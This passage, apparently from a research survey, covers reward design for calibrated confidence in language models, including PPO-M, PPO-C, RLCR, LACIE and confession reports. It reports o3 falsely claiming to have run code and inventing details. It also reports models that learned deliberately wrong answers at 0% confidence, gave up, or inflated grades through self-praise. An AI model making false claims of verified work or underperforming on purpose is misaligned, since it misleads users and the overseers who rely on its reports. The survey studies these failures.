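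This method seems better suited to tricks aimed at one criterion, such as adding a tidy summary to look well organised. A statement like "all instructions are followed" could raise scores on whichever criteria remain, so removing criteria at random may leave most of the statement's reward in place. Random removal could also drop the criterion against self-praise. Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid writing such criteria, but a developer who wanted to use both could exempt that criterion from removal.

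*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) comes closer to the idea behind stripping. It uses fixed automatic checks where possible and shows the grading model only the context needed for each criterion, to prevent shortcuts. Under the same principle, a grader checking the opening date in the bridge answer could see "opened in 1932" without the claim that the answer is complete and accurate. A developer would still have to choose the relevant passages, and could leave out a hedge that applied to them.

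### False claims of completed work in released models

Models have also made false verification claims outside these experiments. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. When a user questioned the claim, the model sometimes defended it with invented details, such as the laptop it had supposedly used.

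Transluce suggested several possible causes. Training may have rewarded answers without checking how the model had reached them. The system also dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked what the model had done, it may have been unable to look it up. Outside researchers could not test these hypotheses without access to OpenAI's training.

The two causes need different remedies. If graders had rewarded statements like "I ran the code", deleting them before grading would remove that reward. But a model that has lost the record of its own work may still guess when a user asks about it. Giving the model its tool log would help prevent such guesses.

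The false claims in o3 can't be attributed specifically to human or automated grading, because either could have rewarded them. But the two kinds of grader may accept different claims. A person looking for a derivation would probably notice that it was missing, even if the answer claimed to meet every criterion. "I ran the tests" sounds like an ordinary report from a colleague, and a person can't easily check it without the log. Self-certification may therefore matter most where language models do the grading, while false claims of verification could mislead both kinds of grader.

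## Training runs that reward accurate confidence

A developer can keep a model's claims about its answers and reward the model when they are accurate, rather than deleting or penalising them. Researchers have tried this with stated probabilities, scored with a reward model or an answer key, and with ordinary wording, scored by its effect on a reader. Most of the models they trained had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

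### Using a reward model instead of an answer key

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high confidence scores even on bad answers, and proposed two corrections. Both fit into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, and neither requires knowing which answers are right.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It takes pairs of answers in which one was chosen and the other rejected, and makes two copies of each, one with a random high confidence score (h) and one with a random low score (l). If r(y, h) is the reward model's score for answer y with high confidence, the loss for a pair is

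−ln σ(r(chosen, h) − r(chosen, l)) − ln σ(r(rejected, l) − r(rejected, h)).

This loss trains the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they express high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. On the rejected answers in RewardBench, the retrained reward model gave higher scores to low confidence, as intended.

But these labels are only relative. Suppose answers of a certain kind win a share π of their comparisons. The loss is then smallest when

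r(y, h) − r(y, l) = ln(π / (1 − π)),

which is positive whenever π is above 0.5. An answer that wins 55% of its comparisons therefore earns more with high confidence than with low, although nobody has checked whether it is right.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. Software removes the confidence score from the answer, and the reward model scores the remaining text. Call that score r̂, the running average of earlier scores Δ, and the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

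r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

PPO-C strips the model's claim of confidence before grading the answer, then rewards the claim separately. The grader is a reward model rather than a person, and the claim is a number in a fixed format, which is much easier to find than a sentence like "I checked this against official records".

If the running average is 1, an answer stated with full confidence gets a reward of 2 if it scores 1.5 and 0 if it scores 0.5. With no confidence, either answer gets 1. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best confidence to state is always 0% or 100%, as with the earlier unsquared penalty.

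Both methods still reduced calibration error. These are the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
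| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The second column of results is a control in which some training prompts asked for a confidence score, but training used the original reward model. Calibration error rose on five of the six tests, and the model's confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model's bias toward high confidence can carry over to the model it trains.

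The corrections seem to have lowered the confidence scores more than they made them informative. On SciQ, PPO-M and PPO-C more than halved the calibration error, but the AUC fell from 0.65 under ordinary PPO to 0.61 and 0.59. A model can reduce its calibration error without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones if it always states a confidence close to its average accuracy. On GSM8K, the trained model got only about one answer in ten right, so its calibration error of 0.80 implies that it still claimed roughly 90% confidence.

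The effect on answer quality was small and mixed. For Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO scored 8.00 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C. On the harder questions of Arena-Hard, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, in the same order. For Mistral-7B, PPO-C scored higher than ordinary PPO on both tests, while PPO-M scored higher only on MT-Bench.

Another team got less encouraging results. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on trivia questions and got calibration errors of 0.33 for PPO-M and 0.36 for PPO-C, compared with 0.35 for the untrained model. Accuracy was lower, at 57% and 53% respectively, compared with 63% for the untrained model. They were comparing the methods with their own, and differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

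### Scoring confidence against an answer key

A developer who has an answer key can use a proper scoring rule. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. They call this RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It is the combination analysed earlier, under which a model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

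They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. In equal shares of the questions, they removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, so that the model sometimes had to guess. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
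|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Calibration may be unusually easy to learn on this dataset, because the model can detect whether the paragraphs it needs are missing. On mathematics, a separately trained model had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy stayed at about 73%.

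The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but this caused only a little of the improvement. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

The grader in these runs compared a short answer with the key and ignored the rest of the response, so persuasive wording couldn't raise the score. The reward for accurate confidence depended only on the model's numerical confidence. This combines the advantages of stripping and a scoring rule, at least where software can recognise a right answer.

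A separate model can also supply the confidence estimate. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to read the correctness-only model's answers and predict which were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar datasets, close to RLCR's figures. A developer could therefore remove the answering model's own claims and show users the second model's estimate, but would have to run two large models. On unfamiliar questions, the second model was also worse than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.58 compared with 0.68.

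An error of 0.21 is still large. A model with that error could give 80% confidence to answers that are right 59% of the time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training domain is often high in absolute terms. When they sampled several responses to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

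Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead. If the model states confidence c, the reward is ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes near-certain wrong answers much more than the Brier score does. Raising the stated confidence on a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so they capped it.

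To stop the model from deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence, the researchers had it answer first, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence that followed. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the stated confidence became more informative, with calibration error falling from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUC rising from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

The gains carried over unevenly to other question sets. The trivia-trained model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA it was 0.29, about the same as before training, although AUC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Other models trained in the same way ended with calibration errors between 0.03 and 0.15 on trivia.

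### When giving up earns more than trying

Small changes to these rewards can make a model stop answering. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared more than a dozen reward functions on three models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows six of them, with Qwen 2.5 (3B)'s accuracy on a version of HotpotQA that also has paragraphs missing:

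| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic only | ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 1 + ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 2.0% |

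With the Brier or logarithmic score alone, and nothing holding the answers fixed, the models learned to be wrong and say so. Doubling the Brier penalty had a similar but smaller effect. Under that reward, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so it beats an honest attempt at any question the model will probably get wrong. With the logarithmic term, an honest attempt is worth making only above about 65%. That fits the results, in which the logarithmic version did more damage and hard questions lost the largest share of their accuracy.

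Some of the lost answers were responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Many users would prefer that to a guess, but the double Brier reward is the same for an invented answer with 0% confidence.

The incentive can also stop a model from learning. On the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 got almost no answers right when trained with either the double Brier or the combined logarithmic reward, while the version trained only for correctness got 39% to 53% right, depending on difficulty. A model that starts below the threshold may learn to give up before it learns to solve the problems.

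Other rewards left the models overconfident. The correctness-only reward, which ignores the stated confidence, was the worst, and one that Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-1000 was only slightly better. Overconfidence-1000 is a proper scoring rule, but its penalties for overstatement are tiny. By its formula, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses about 0.009 points on average by stating near-certainty, compared with 0.09 under the Brier term. Random variation in training could easily hide a difference that small. A developer therefore has to check the size of the penalty as well as where the reward peaks.

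On the BigMath dataset, Qwen 2.5 was well calibrated with both the correctness-and-Brier reward and a hybrid reward. The hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence, and it penalizes overstated confidence more than understated confidence. In theory the hybrid never rewards giving up, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was 33% with the hybrid and 53% with the correctness-only reward, so a theoretical guarantee does not ensure that training goes well.

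The rewards fell in the same order, from overconfident to cautious, for the other models and datasets, except for Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath. That model often produced invalidly formatted output, which lowered its measured accuracy and distorted its calibration. For example, suppose a model states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but the grader can't read a fifth of its answers and marks them wrong. Measured accuracy drops to 48%, and the model appears overconfident by 12 points. If the reward also counts unreadable answers as wrong, the model learns to state how often its answers will be readable and marked correct.

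### Training on readers' reactions

Numeric confidence is easy to score, but users mostly see words. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on whether their wording led a listener to the right decision. Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another copy of the model played the listener and accepted or rejected each response based on how confident it sounded.

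To stop the listener from relying on its own knowledge, the researchers deleted the answer from the response and left the surrounding language. This is stripping in reverse, since the listener saw the confidence without the content. An answer key then determined whether acceptance was justified, and the researchers ranked the outcomes:

1. a right answer that the listener accepted, or a wrong one that it rejected
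2. a right answer that it rejected
3. a wrong answer that it accepted

They turned these rankings into preference pairs and trained the models on them with direct preference optimisation. A wrong answer expressed with doubt ranks as high as a right answer expressed with confidence, so the training rewards honest signals of confidence without rewarding knowledge. In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, by contrast, a hedged wrong answer ranks below a hedged right one.

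Five people then judged answers to 100 questions from Mistral-7B before and after training. Leaving out questions whose answers they already knew, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before training and 41% afterwards, and they accepted right answers almost as often as before. The sample is small, but it shows that training a model against a simulated listener can help real listeners.

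Part of the improvement came from giving fewer answers. On a larger set of trivia questions, the share of responses with no identifiable answer rose from 1% to 25%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Ordinary human ratings could undo this training, because refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

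When the model was right, it often sounded more authoritative and added more detail. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users might find this tone off-putting. The training rewards an assertive tone wherever it helps the listener, which a flat penalty on boosters would prevent.

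Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs. A model writes a paragraph on a topic without seeing the question a reader will have to answer. The reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. The reward is −0.51 if the reader gives the correct answer 60%, and −2.30 if the reader gives it 10%. An unsure model therefore gets a better reward, on average, by mentioning several plausible answers with suitable doubts than by asserting one.

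The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into one, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. They trained Llama 2 on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning with an automated reader in place of people. The reader could assign probabilities that added up to more than 100%, so the researchers deducted points to stop the model from exploiting this.

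On trivia questions, human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from paragraphs written by a model trained only to be factual, and the forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the result also held for science and biomedical questions. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment measured the information in the text more than the choices people would make in daily life.

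### A separate report on the answer

A model may still have to choose between admitting a fault and earning a high score. OpenAI's "confessions" work, from December 2025, avoids this choice by having the model write a separate report on its answer and rewarding the report for honesty alone. The total reward has the form

score for the answer + score for the report's honesty,

and an admission in the report doesn't lower the first term. A model that skipped the tests can say so there and lose nothing. If it made the same admission in the answer, a grader might mark the answer down.

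Confessions keep self-assessment out of the main score only if the main grader gives no credit for such claims in the answer itself. Otherwise a model could write "I ran the tests" in the answer, be rewarded for it, and admit in the report that it didn't. A user who saw only the answer would still be misled. Confessions would therefore work best alongside stripping, which removes the reward for the false claim, while the report gives the developer an honest account. If the developer later used admissions to lower the main score, training would reward concealment again.

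The honesty grader needs evidence too, and a tool log won't always be enough. For example, it is hard to grade the statement "My figure for the cost of the bridge may be wrong" without knowing the actual cost.

### Beyond short questions with known answers

Most of these methods are limited to questions with an answer key, which RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt*, LACIE and linguistic calibration all need during training. PPO-M and PPO-C instead treat a reward model's scores as the truth, and their weaker results suggest that this makes training less effective. *Rewarding Doubt* proposes using a language model to judge correctness where no key exists, but errors that the judge missed would inflate the stated confidence.

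It is also unclear whether training a model to state accurate numbers makes its wording accurate. The tests of PPO-M, PPO-C, RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt*, and the comparison by Tan and colleagues, all measured stated scores. None of them checked whether a model that had learned to state 60% would also start writing "probably" when nobody asked for a number. Software could turn the numbers into phrases before users see the answer. Band and colleagues did the reverse in one evaluation, using a language model to convert phrases into probabilities, guided by a list from a study of how people interpret such phrases.

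Long answers need more than one confidence score. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. A single score of 36% would be accurate, but it would make a fairly reliable answer look poor, and the reader wouldn't know which claim to check.

*Rewarding Doubt* moved closer to separate scores by using questions that have several right answers. The model trained on single answers had a calibration error of 0.18 on these questions, compared with 0.53 for the untrained model. Training on lists of answers reduced the error further, to 0.08 in one comparison and 0.11 in another.

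The best evidence on continuous prose comes from Band and colleagues, who asked their trivia-trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked every factual claim. Its claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the models that hadn't learned to express confidence. The researchers attribute part of this improvement in accuracy to less precise claims. The biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gave a 75% chance that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, but used the word "certain" for the claim that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. A model can therefore be well calibrated by expressing certainty only about statements that are hard to get wrong.
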